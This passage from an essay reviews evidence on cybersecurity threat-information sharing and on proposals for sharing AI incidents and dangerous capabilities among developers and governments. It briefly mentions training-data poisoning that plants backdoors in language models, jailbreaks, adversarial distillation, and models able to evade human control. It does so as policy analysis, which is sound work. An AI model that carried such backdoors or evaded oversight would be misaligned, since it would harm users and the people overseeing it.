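Britain started earlier and put more emphasis on discussion. In 2013 its government launched the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership, a members-only website where companies could post warnings, ask questions and talk to government analysts. Such discussions can provide the context that many recipients found lacking in the American feed, but they take more staff time, and a mail filter can't act on them.

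The European Union has concentrated on helping companies set up their own exchanges. Article 29 of NIS2, a cybersecurity directive adopted in 2022, requires member states to ensure that organizations can voluntarily share information about threats, vulnerabilities, attack methods and near misses. Organizations subject to the directive must tell the authorities when they join or leave a sharing arrangement. The article doesn't protect them from lawsuits, and they still have to comply with competition and data protection law. The directive thus encourages a European bank to describe an attack that nearly succeeded, but the bank has less legal protection than Bank A if somebody objects.

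## Evidence on why firms share and what sharing yields

In *An Economics Perspective on the Sharing of Information Related to Security Breaches*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn asked why a company would join one of the new ISACs, whether it would fully reveal its breaches, whether members would free-ride, and whether the centers would make society better off. They wanted researchers to test the answers on real exchanges. Researchers have since interviewed people who share threat information and tracked a good deal of what they pass on. Most of the measurements cover public feeds, security vendors and volunteer groups, which outsiders can observe more easily than an ISAC's private reports.

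### What practitioners say

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda et al., 2026) surveyed 18 analysts, researchers and engineers at five organizations that have threat intelligence teams. The most common difficulty, reported by 17 of them, was making sure that what they shared didn't reveal private information about people or their organization. Thirteen had trouble finding the relevant events in noisy logs, ten found it laborious to match what they saw to standard categories of attack methods, and seven struggled with the different formats that exchanges require. All 18 already produce and share threat intelligence as part of their jobs, so the survey leaves out firms that never started sharing. Analysts are also more likely than lawyers or chief executives to notice these practical difficulties.

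Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees talked more about who would receive the information. After Edward Snowden's revelations, several hesitated to share with any US agency, whatever the formal rules, because they expected bad publicity if the sharing came to light. A federal employee agreed that the government was "battling a lot of perception". But the government's powers can also be a reason to share. One practitioner pointed out that only law enforcement can get court orders and put attackers in jail.

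Small firms want control over their information. Shojaifar and Fricker (2020), in *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing*, interviewed security chiefs or senior managers at seven small and medium-sized technology companies in five EU countries. They showed each interviewee a consent form for a tool that asks companies about their security and gives advice. A company could refuse to share its answers, let the tool process them automatically, or also let researchers use them anonymously. All seven interviewees thought anonymity made sharing less risky, and several said that having a choice increased their trust. One said he would need to check with his boss. Another would not answer free-text questions, regardless of the form's terms, because the answers might identify the company.

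Shojaifar and Fricker conclude that a consent form made security chiefs more willing to share. However, they showed participants a picture of the form and asked how they felt about it, and did not check whether companies then shared more. The form also asked for permission to use their answers in research, which is less threatening than telling a competitor about a break-in.

Hardly any of these interviewees named competition as their own reason for silence, although it appears in the wider literature. Shojaifar and Fricker list competitive disadvantage among the known obstacles, along with bad publicity, lack of trust, doubt that the police will catch anyone, and the belief that an incident was too minor to report. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are rival security companies, writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* (2025) that the industry has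 talked about sharing for decades but has struggled to do it well at scale, especially under competitive pressure.

Fear of exposure appears in every group, from small firms to specialists whose job is to share information. The evidence on legal fears is more mixed. Concerns about staff time and usefulness come mostly from people who have tried to share information or use what others sent, probably because these problems are hard to see without that experience.

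### The work of preparing a report

Most practitioners still prepare reports by hand or with simple scripts, as Bank A's analyst did. Only three of the 18 in Vasan and colleagues' survey used large language models to analyze logs for intelligence they could share.

To see whether such models could do more, Vasan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, a model that organizations can run on their own computers. They inserted details of an invented victim, such as employees' names and internal network addresses, into published accounts of real attacks. Each model had to remove the details that identified the victim and keep those that described the attacker. This is difficult because a victim's machine name can look exactly like an attacker's.

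The four test reports contained 92 identifying details. When the instructions put privacy first, no model missed more than three. But GPT-5.5 also removed 50 items that identified nobody, about a third of everything it took out. When the instructions put usefulness first, the models missed between three and ten details. Some details are hard even for a person to classify. For example, an internal address may identify the victim and also show the attacker's route, so somebody has to decide which matters more.

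The models did worse at finding indicators in raw records of malicious programs. They found only 25 to 31% of the indicators that human analysts had marked, and between about a fifth and a half of what they reported was wrong. Their output was always a valid STIX file, but the files included connections that the evidence did not support. Such errors could spread quickly, because a program like Bank B's mail filter would load the file without anyone reading it.

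Newer models may do better, and even these could make sharing easier by saving an analyst some time, if she checked their work. But a bank that sends an unedited incident report to an outside AI company for redaction has already disclosed the report to that company. The bank can avoid this by running a model on its own machines. GLM 5.2, which can be run this way, was about as good at redaction as the other two.

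### Who contributes

Studies that count contributions find that a few people or companies supply nearly all of them. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, the large volunteer group of 2020, and told its members they were studying it. The coalition had admitted 738 people to its online group for submitting machine-readable indicators. Only 47 submitted any, and ten of them made 90% of the contributions. The two most active contributors posted on a fixed schedule and said they took their lists from public records of new domains and security certificates.

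Contributions are similarly concentrated in other open communities. At PhishTank, where volunteers report fake login pages, the top ten contributors made 69.9% of submissions. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) examines 1,853 public collections of YARA rules, which describe patterns that help identify malicious files. The collections contained more than 8.4 million rules, most of them duplicates. Just 1.3% of contributors accounted for 80% of the impact, measured by how widely others adopted their rules.

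This is weak evidence that members were withholding anything, although it looks like the free-riding that the economic models predict and resembles the record of the federal feed. Most of the coalition's volunteers may never have found a malicious domain that others had missed. Open-source software projects also depend on a few people for most of their code, and nobody assumes that the other users are withholding code. The simplest models also predict no sharing at all, yet some members shared in every one of these communities.

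A better test would start with a company that has useful information and track what the company does with it. To do this, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, wrote harmless programs that imitated malware and submitted them to 30 security vendors. Each time someone ran one of these programs, it contacted a unique web address and left behind a copy of itself with a new serial number. If a different company later ran the copy or looked up the address, the researchers could trace it to its source.

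Of the 30 vendors, 67% analyzed the program, but only 17% shared what they learned. Antivirus companies generally received more than they passed on. Much of the exchange depended on four vendors that acted as hubs, collecting information and redistributing it. One antivirus company appeared to wait about two days before passing the program to a hub. Galloway and colleagues note that a delay can give a vendor exclusive information for its own feed, but it also means everyone else must wait longer to block the threat.

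Some of these vendors may have shared in ways that left no trace, or decided that a harmless program was not worth passing on. Even so, this is stronger evidence of withholding than a count of members that shared nothing, because most of the vendors had analyzed the program and so had something to share.

The result also seems to contradict Gal-Or and Ghose, whose model predicts more sharing among firms with similar products, since security vendors often sell close substitutes. But the model concerns firms that sell something other than the shared information, while a company that sells a threat feed gives away part of its product when it shares. Banks don't have this reason to hold back, and neither do AI developers unless they decide to sell such information.

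What people share also seems to depend on how much it reveals. *Who Shares What?* (Walter, Sauerwein and Woods, 2026) classified 9,728 talks given at ten security conferences between 2014 and 2022. Prevention and detection were the most common subjects. The leading academic conferences and two large hacker conferences, Black Hat and DEF CON, covered response and recovery inconsistently. Insurance conferences, whose audiences pay for the damage, gave more attention to incident response. Speakers may find it less embarrassing to describe how to stop an attack than how they recovered from one, or organizers may find new attacks and defenses more interesting.

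### Trust and reciprocity

Practitioners consistently say that trust matters, and some of their behavior supports this. Sedenberg and Dempsey attribute part of FS-ISAC's early success to New York, where many of the banks' security staff worked near each other and already knew each other. In August 2016 the press reported that eight of the largest US banks had formed their own sharing group within FS-ISAC's network. They would have had less need for it if they had been equally comfortable sharing with thousands of members. But the eight also have similar systems and attackers, so they may have wanted more relevant information as well as a more trustworthy audience.

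Some exchanges require members to contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires daily submissions. Facebook's ThreatExchange, which began as a way to deal with spam and malware hitting several large internet companies, also made participation a condition of membership. Such a rule should produce more contributions per member than the COVID-19 coalition got. A higher rate wouldn't prove that the rule changed anyone's behavior, because companies with little to offer can't join. A rule also can't guarantee that an exchange stays active. When Sedenberg and Dempsey checked the ThreatExchange homepage in October 2017, Facebook had not updated it for over a year.

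The COVID-19 coalition worked without reciprocity. Anyone could join its main chat or use its blocklist for free. Microsoft, the security company Symantec and others gave it data anyway. The coalition reported in May 2020 that computers at more than 60,000 internet addresses had used the list. A shared emergency can evidently lead companies to give away information that they would normally sell or keep.

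This generosity did not last. Activity in the coalition's chat peaked about a week and a half after it opened, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day. Sophos' *lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020), an organizer's account from that October, still describes plans to make the coalition permanent so that volunteers could start faster in the next crisis. In its last update, in February 2021, the coalition said it was in "low battery mode".

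The effect of anonymity is less clear than the small firms' answers suggest. Shojaifar and Fricker mention earlier research in which anonymity reduced knowledge sharing in online communities because people could use it to attack each other's opinions. Anonymity may still make a security chief more willing to disclose an embarrassing weakness. If so, it would help most with information that could hurt the sharer.

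### Feeds that rarely overlap

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, found that threat feeds have little in common. If several companies watched the same attackers equally well, their lists of malicious addresses would be similar. Li's team also could not identify a way to tell a good feed from a bad one, according to Walter and colleagues.

A firm that pays for threat intelligence can still miss threats or learn of them late. *A different cup of TI?* (2020) reports that few indicators appeared in the feeds of both commercial vendors it compares, and those that did appeared in one feed an average of a month before the other. A bank that subscribed only to the slower vendor could therefore have been exposed for a month to a malicious address that a competitor was already blocking.

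Customers keep buying such feeds, and 14 interviews for the same study help explain why. The security professionals who used paid intelligence cared less about how many threats it covered than about saving their analysts' time, and they judged it mostly by informal impressions. The usual measurements may miss much of what makes shared information valuable, such as an explanation that saves an analyst a day of research. Customers may also be unable to tell how much their feeds leave out.

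Low overlap is a reason to share, since each feed contains threats that the others lack. An earlier study that Bouwman and colleagues cite in *Helping hands* found that anti-phishing companies missed many fake websites aimed at their own customers while competitors found them. But low overlap can also mean that some entries are wrong, or that each company watches attackers who don't concern the others. Combining the feeds would then produce more false alarms or more irrelevant information.

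### What pooling adds

Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015), in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, simulated what organizations could gain by combining their records. They used two billion entries of suspicious internet addresses from DShield, which collects security logs from many contributors. They repeatedly chose 100 contributors at random and tried to predict which addresses would attack each one next, using either that contributor's logs alone or combined with those of selected partners. The prediction method gave more weight to recent attacks.

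Sharing increased the number of correct predictions by up to 105% on average and reduced the rate of false alarms. The benefit depended heavily on the choice of partner and on what was shared, and some combinations hardly helped. Contributors that had already suffered attacks from the same addresses could learn a lot from each other, because those attackers tended to return.

Freudiger and colleagues also found that partners did almost as well if they shared only information about attackers they had in common. Bank A and Bank B could use cryptography to find these attackers without showing anyone their full logs. The procedure would reveal only which addresses appear in both sets of logs. The banks could first calculate how similar their logs are, and stop if sharing didn't look worthwhile. Sharing only information about common attackers would reduce what each bank has to disclose, but it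 would not warn Bank B about an attacker that only Bank A has seen. The procedure also depends on both banks using their real logs.

This simulation used data that contributors had already given away, so it shows what sharing could achieve if firms agreed to it. There is also some evidence from a working exchange. According to Bouwman and colleagues, Thomas and others found in 2016 that a threat exchange based at Google, open only to participants, could have more impact than separate systems for stopping abuse.

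The COVID-19 coalition's results were more mixed. Someone had already acted against 58.4% of the domains on its blocklist before the coalition listed them, for example by suspending the domains or adding browser warnings. The list was much more useful for pandemic-related domains, only 25.1% of which had already drawn a response. But these made up only 1.4 to 3.6% of the list, which contained slightly more domains with the word "whatsapp" than domains with words related to COVID-19.

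Only 5.14% of the domains that volunteers submitted through the online group reached the blocklist, largely because the coalition usually required ten security products to flag a domain. This requirement excluded many of the new threats that the group had set out to find. In June the organizers introduced a tool that let members check reports themselves, but most of the volunteers had stopped participating by then.

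The checks kept errors low. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 domains within four hours of their appearance on the list and judged three to be legitimate. Another 26 were clearly abusive, though only five of these had a visible connection to COVID-19, and 71% of the sites were unavailable. They also checked 250 domains from a pandemic blocklist published by the company DomainTools. That list had more real COVID-19 abuse, at 6%, but 13% of its domains were legitimate, including one that belonged to a supplier of welding equipment in Wuhan.

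### Warnings that arrive too late

Even a correct address is of limited use once the attacker has stopped using it. Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* with indicators of compromise from two leading commercial vendors. A partner organization searched a year of network records from several government bodies for each indicator, up to 150 days before and after the vendor published it, and found about a billion matches. Among the indicators that appeared in the records, 81% pointed to servers or other resources that attackers had apparently stopped using before customers received the warning. One of the two vendors published its indicators about 30 days after the attackers' activity had peaked.

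US officials have argued that publishing such information hurts hostile governments by forcing their hackers to replace equipment and methods. Publication has little effect on hackers who have already replaced them. Bouwman and colleagues found that the chance of seeing a given indicator on a given day fell by a statistically significant 3.2 percentage points after publication, but their model explained only 8.2% of the variation, so other factors must have mattered more.

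These networks probably attract spies more than thieves, and spies may behave differently from the criminals who target banks. Ordinary criminals can be even faster, though. In an earlier study of spam, senders used 66% of the abusive addresses for only one day. Other research suggests that fresh warnings are more useful. At one security company, new detection rules triggered most of their alerts within a week.

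A company can still use an old indicator to search its past records and discover a break-in it missed at the time. This might limit the damage, but most people who call for faster sharing have a different benefit in mind, which is stopping the attack at the mail filter.

When information spread in Galloway and colleagues' test, services that block dangerous domains often acted within a day, while companies that register domains took 8 to 11 days to suspend one. Slow sharing between vendors lengthened the time until a block or suspension by up to 20%. Only two of the 30 vendors contributed to a suspension, so widespread analysis did not automatically lead to action.

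### Legal protection and behavior

The 2015 Act was the largest attempt to change firms' incentives, but there is little sign that it made them share more. Two years after it passed, Sedenberg and Dempsey found no evidence that it had. Several of their interviewees said its protection from lawsuits had not changed how risky sharing seemed. They also thought that Congress had accepted companies' complaints about liability without first finding out which exchanges worked and why. A small set of interviews can't rule out an effect on other companies, and two years may have been too short for cautious firms to change their habits. But low participation in the federal feed and reports that sharing continued when the Act lapsed also suggest that it had little effect.

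*The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry* (Yang, Kwon and Lee, 2020) compares US security companies with companies in other industries before and after the Act. The security companies' market value rose relative to the value of their assets, mainly at large firms, whose sales also grew faster. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that businesses invested more in security once the government was helping them share information.

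If they are right, the Act led firms to spend more on security, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model firms that receive information spend less on their own protection. But the comparison does not measure how much anyone shared. Demand for security products could have grown after 2015 for other reasons, such as publicity about large breaches, which would also have raised the value of security companies relative to firms in other industries.

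### Whether sharing prevents breaches

None of these studies shows that companies suffer fewer breaches because they share threat information. Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about six million records from public sources for *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, and they also observe that little empirical research has examined how well such data prevents attacks. Vasan and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on threat intelligence and found only 16 about producing and sharing it. Most of those 16 either evaluated information that had already been shared or proposed technical standards.

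The closest result comes from hospitals that shared patients' medical records rather than warnings about attackers. Sunil Wattal and colleagues, in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015, some of which joined exchanges for sending each other these records. Joining reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35%, even though sharing records could give thieves more opportunities. The reduction was larger in states with laws on the security of such exchanges, and hospitals adopted more security software after they joined. The improvement may therefore have come from the security that the exchanges and state laws demanded, so an ISAC that only distributes indicators might not have the same effect.

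A similar study of threat information would be hard to run. Companies that join an ISAC and contribute to it tend to have larger security teams, so they might suffer fewer breaches even if they never read an alert. They might also report more breaches, because they are better at noticing them. An ISAC could avoid the first problem by connecting new members to its feed in random order and comparing those who already had it with those still waiting. The study would need many members, because serious breaches are rare, and all of them would have to tell the researchers about every breach they found.

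## Proposals for an AI counterpart, from 2018

AI researchers began to borrow the idea of sharing threat information before anyone had shown that it prevents breaches. An early example is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Brundage, Avin and colleagues that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They recommended that AI researchers adopt practices from computer security. In an appendix of research questions, they called ISACs and ISAOs "somewhat analogous" to an arrangement they had in mind for AI.

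The analogy is loose, because ISAC members share information about attacks so that more people can defend themselves, whereas Brundage and colleagues wanted to limit who learned about dangerous discoveries. Under their proposal, a laboratory that built an AI system unusually good at automated hacking would share it only with organizations that met certain criteria, such as having established security routines or agreeing to random inspections by other members or an outside agency. Together they would study the danger and publish the work if they found it harmless. The laboratory would get some of the benefit of open research, because more people would be looking for problems, without handing the system to criminals.

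Brundage and colleagues left most of the design open. They asked what existing ISACs had achieved, how competing groups could build trust, and whether an incentive such as a shared computing cluster would persuade them to take part. They also asked what would count as a patch for an AI system, a question CERT/CC still faces with jailbreaks.

In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI policy. They suggested that committees explore whether the country needed an AI-focused ISAC to connect AI companies with the federal government and help monitor AI risks. The senators did not say what such a center would collect, and "AI risks" could mean anything from a stolen model to a biased hiring tool.

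### Reporting dangerous capabilities

A month later, a group of policy researchers who had consulted 66 experts published a much more detailed plan. They adapted coordinated disclosure, which CERT/CC uses for software flaws, to what they called dual-use capabilities. These are AI model abilities that seriously threaten public safety or security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, attacking computers without human help, or evading human control. Some can also be useful for defense.

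In one of the group's scenarios, a developer tests a model partway through training and discovers that it can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The developer is the "finder" here, but a finder could also be a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester. The developer reports the discovery to a coordinator, ideally a new government office. The report identifies the model and describes the tests, their results and the developer's precautions. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a competitor or thief could use.

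The coordinator then decides which agency should handle the report. This one goes to CISA, which leads a working group on cyber threats, while a report about biological weapons would go to the Department of Health and Human Services. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and achieves little with it.

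This differs from ordinary coordinated disclosure in two ways. A manufacturer can fix a flaw in its own product, but an AI developer can't stop others from building a model with the same capability, so power companies, hospitals and others have to prepare for it. The developer may also be the only one who knows about the capability, so no outsider can set a publication deadline. The group therefore wanted Congress to require developers to report such capabilities, with sanctions for missing or inaccurate reports.

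Such a duty could discourage testing, just as a duty to report breaches gives firms less reason to look for them. The group also wanted Congress to fund government testing of AI models, which would make it riskier for a developer to ignore a dangerous capability. The coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is about two thirds of what CISA's automated feed costs.

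In an appendix, the group compared its plan with the senators' AI-focused ISAC. ISACs are usually private, but the group preferred to put the work inside government because the information could affect national security and would need very strong protection. It also wanted a narrower scope, because a center that accepted reports on every AI risk might receive too many to notice an urgent one quickly.

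The argument for a narrow scope is convincing, but the choice of a government host is more debatable. The group's interviews suggested that companies feared leaks of shared information would expose trade secrets or damage their reputations. The group proposed exempting trade secrets from public records requests, which would address only some of these fears. Government offices can also lose staff, as CISA, one of the four hosts the group considered, did in 2025. As a fallback, the group suggested a non-governmental coordinator similar to CERT/CC, which would not need new legislation and might hire more easily.

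### MITRE's incident exchange

MITRE, a non-profit that runs the CVE catalog of software flaws for CISA, built an exchange for AI incidents. It announced the AI Incident Sharing initiative on October 2, 2024, after working with more than 15 organizations (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and a group of trusted organizations receives anonymized data.

*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system is based on STIX, the format that FS-ISAC and CISA use for threat indicators. Colter and colleagues consider it useful to know which AI components and users an incident affected, who the attacker was and how the incident was detected. The initiative also covers accidents, so the hospital whose AI system left out a drug allergy could submit a report, although it would have no attacker to describe. The paper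 compares the initiative to the CVE catalog and to a program that MITRE runs for sharing aviation safety data.

IT Brew (2024) reported that organizations submit incidents to MITRE "in exchange for membership" in the group that receives the data. In its own announcement, MITRE said only that an organization that submits an incident "will be considered" for membership, and it mentioned no duty to keep contributing. A company could therefore join by reporting something minor and then only read what others send.

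The project's participants included Microsoft, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, several security firms and FS-ISAC. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not listed. Most participants use or protect AI systems, so they can describe what went wrong in practice, but they may not know why a model failed.

*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, May 2025) named faster incident sharing as one of the project's four goals. A year later, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) described progress mainly on ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of methods for attacking AI systems. The project had helped add or update more than 45 techniques, 10 defenses and 20 case studies, and MITRE had started updating the catalog monthly. Cunningham and Dotter do not report how many incidents organizations submitted or received, so it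 is hard to tell how much private sharing takes place.

The public work is useful in itself. One case study concerns Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many computers. Attackers exploited a weakness in it for seven months and hijacked computing power worth an estimated $1 billion. Security scans had missed the weakness because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or an intended feature. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer without constant supervision. The investigation drew on incidents the AI security community had reported. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team mapped the attacks and identified the techniques that attackers depend on most. Anyone can read these analyses, so they resemble CERT/CC's public notes more than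 an ISAC's private alerts.

### Sharing between national institutes

Governments that test AI models also have to decide what to tell each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers this question for the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that evaluate advanced models and have since changed their names. Both belong to an international network but have better access to information than most other members because frontier AI developers operate in their countries.

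Thurnherr's test is whether the information might be a company's property, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. She sorts information into three tiers:

- "No Brainers", which the two institutes should share by default, include testing standards, definitions of AI incidents and lessons about running an institute.
- The "Gray Area" includes detailed testing methods and the results of tests on models that are already public. The institutes should decide case by case.
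- "High Trust" information includes test results for unreleased models, companies' trade secrets and reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. The institutes should not share it with the whole network, but might share it with a close ally.

The institutes would thus agree on what an AI incident is but keep detailed accounts of break-ins at AI companies to themselves. Thurnherr would withhold these accounts because they could show someone else how to steal a model. Companies might also stop confiding in an institute that passed on their secrets. She does not rule out sharing less detailed reports.

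### A new center or the existing ones

Two research agendas from 2026 call for a center that includes AI developers. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) are concerned about attackers who secretly alter AI models, for example by planting malicious documents in their training data. They cite research at Anthropic in which 250 such documents were enough to give models of different sizes a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker can trigger later.

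Sharing a list of these documents would be a lot like sharing Bank A's three phishing addresses. Several developers may collect the same pages from the public internet, so a warning from one would let the others remove them. The warning could also reveal something about the developer's training data and how well it filters that data.

Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center for five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the large cloud companies and national security agencies. Companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. The agencies would tell the companies who was behind an attack, warn them about unpublished vulnerabilities and alert them to operations in progress. Banerjee and Aarne object that the AI-ISAC the US government called for in July 2025 focuses on infrastructure companies that use AI and leaves out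 the companies that develop it.

They also point out that existing antitrust protections may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning. They want the department to create a safe harbor, although only Congress could grant a binding one.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other organizations, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among measures to improve AI security and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated organization, such as an ISAC for AI, that would cover near misses and failures as well as attacks. They argue that existing channels are not designed to collect AI incidents from competing developers, remove sensitive details and pass on the lessons. Incidents also need to be shared quickly, because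 a vulnerability may become irrelevant within months as models change.

Gekker and colleagues write that ISACs "have proven effective" in finance, energy and health care, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that it could profit from some of their recommendations. The examples they give of such recommendations mostly concern testing, auditing and standards, so this conflict of interest matters less for the proposed center.

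IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, sees no need for a new organization. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the government's July 2025 plan, argues that AI is just one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing, and part of an ISAC's job is to consider all threats together. IT-ISAC already has forums for discussing AI threats, and it says the government is free to share what it knows with existing centers.

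IT-ISAC has a stake in this argument, because a new center could compete with it for members and attention. But the argument is strong where criminals use AI against ordinary targets. Bank B needs to block a fake payroll email whether a person or a model wrote it, and its existing exchange can distribute the address. The argument is much weaker for faults in AI systems. An ISAC that tracks attackers would have little reason to investigate the hospital's missing drug allergy, and its analysts might not know how.

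### Who would have to contribute

The proposals differ most in what would be shared and who would host the exchange. A dash in the table means the proposal does not address that point.

| Proposal | Information | Recipients | Host | Protection | Answer to free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Hazardous AI capabilities | Vetted organizations | — | Entry criteria and possible inspections | — |
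| Senate roadmap | AI risks in general | AI companies and government | An ISAC, if needed | — | — |
| 2024 disclosure plan | Dual-use capabilities | Agencies and others who can respond | Government office | Secure handling; trade secrets left out | Legal duty to report, with sanctions |
| MITRE | Attacks and accidents involving AI | Approved organizations | MITRE | Anonymized data | Contributors considered for membership |
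| Thurnherr | Mainly standards and research; some test results | National AI safety institutes | The institutes' network | Sensitive information withheld | — |
| Banerjee and Aarne | Attacks on AI developers; government intelligence | Developers, cloud companies and security agencies | Center set up by Homeland Security | Antitrust safe harbor | — |
| Gekker and colleagues | Incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and lessons | Developers, major users and government | New ISAC or similar body | Anonymity, limits on use and legal safe harbors | Fees, expected contributions and access tied to reporting |
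| IT-ISAC | Threats from attackers who use AI | ISAC members and government | Existing ISACs | Existing trusted channels | — |

The last column is empty for Brundage and colleagues, the senators, Thurnherr, Banerjee and Aarne, and IT-ISAC. The gap matters less for Thurnherr's proposal, because the British and American institutes would gain from common standards even if the other institutes had little to share in return. The inspections that Brundage and colleagues suggested might show whether a member protects the information it receives, but they were not meant to check whether it shares its own discoveries.

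The gap is more serious in Banerjee and Aarne's plan, which relies on reports from just five competing developers. Sharing in Naghizadeh and Liu's model depends on firms noticing when one of them withholds information, but if one of the five developers found malicious documents in its training data and didn't report them, the other four would probably never find out.

Gekker and colleagues offer the most remedies, though some are weaker than others. Membership fees would pay for analysts without giving anyone a reason to report, as FS-ISAC's dues show. Tying access to reporting would give developers that reason, but it could shut out a small company that has nothing to report. A large company could meet the requirement by reporting a few harmless jailbreaks and still not disclose a poisoned model.

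## Exchange among AI developers and the antitrust question

The largest AI developers were already sharing some information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum when the 2026 proposals appeared. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about dangers specific to frontier AI, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

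### The Forum's agreement

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards. Threats are attempts to break into models or tamper with them, so this category includes ordinary threat indicators. Capabilities of concern resemble the dual-use capabilities in the 2024 disclosure plan, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. ISACs have no real equivalent of this last category, because a developer can find such a capability in its own model before any attack.

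The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the engineers who work on these problems would get information they could use. The agreement covers serious risks to national security and public safety, so the hospital whose AI system left out a drug allergy would probably fall outside it.

The Frontier Model Forum lets members use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving their safeguards, testing their models, preparing for incidents, looking for the same flaw in their own systems and doing safety research. The Traffic Light Protocol, by contrast, mostly controls who receives information. A limit on use matters more among direct competitors, but it is also harder to check. If Google learned from OpenAI how to make a model resist a jailbreak, and the method also made the model more useful to customers, OpenAI could hardly tell whether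 Google had used it for safety alone.

Members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year defining what the companies could share and how to protect it. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler approach, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

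The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the information members had shared. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. By May, the Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but did not describe any of them.

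The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI developers, and it is exploring exchanges with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. In August 2026, its membership still did not include any startup or SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The Forum has not published the text of the agreement or said how many reports members exchange, which members send them, or what happens to a member that withholds information. A single company could have supplied most of the jailbreaks, as a few contributors did in the open communities researchers have measured.

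Six companies that expect to deal with each other for years should cooperate more easily than strangers would, provided they can tell when one of them withholds information. They might notice a withheld jailbreak, because outsiders can test public models and see that one company has quietly fixed a problem the others still have. But they would almost certainly not notice if a developer found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model and told nobody.

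### Signs of model copying

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a more capable one, which companies often do legitimately with their own models. The three developers object to competitors, mainly in China, who collect answers from the developers' models on a huge scale, in violation of the developers' terms of service.

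Sharing can help AI developers detect a company that is copying several of their models. Such a company might spread its questions over thousands of accounts so that no single account looks unusual. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared network addresses and patterns of use, they could connect accounts that each had seen separately. They could also compare hashed prompts, which are fingerprints of users' questions, to find questions they had all received without showing each other the text.

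The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, nevertheless told Congress that antitrust law had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). His account is compatible with Bloomberg's report if the companies exchange signs of copying but decide separately what to do about them. A joint decision to cut off the same customer could look like a boycott.

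Meserole (2026) argued in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that copying is a safety problem because the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. If the copier then releases the model for anyone to download, criminals can use it with no company watching for misuse. Meserole also warned that foreign governments could use copied abilities to attack American infrastructure. He told Congress that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut this lead to between four and six months.

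A copy can also take customers from the company that paid to develop the original. The sharing therefore protects both safety and revenue, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which matters more to the companies. It would mainly protect revenue if a rival copied a model, kept strong safeguards and sold access at a lower price. Such a copy would not add much danger, but it could still violate the original developer's terms of service.

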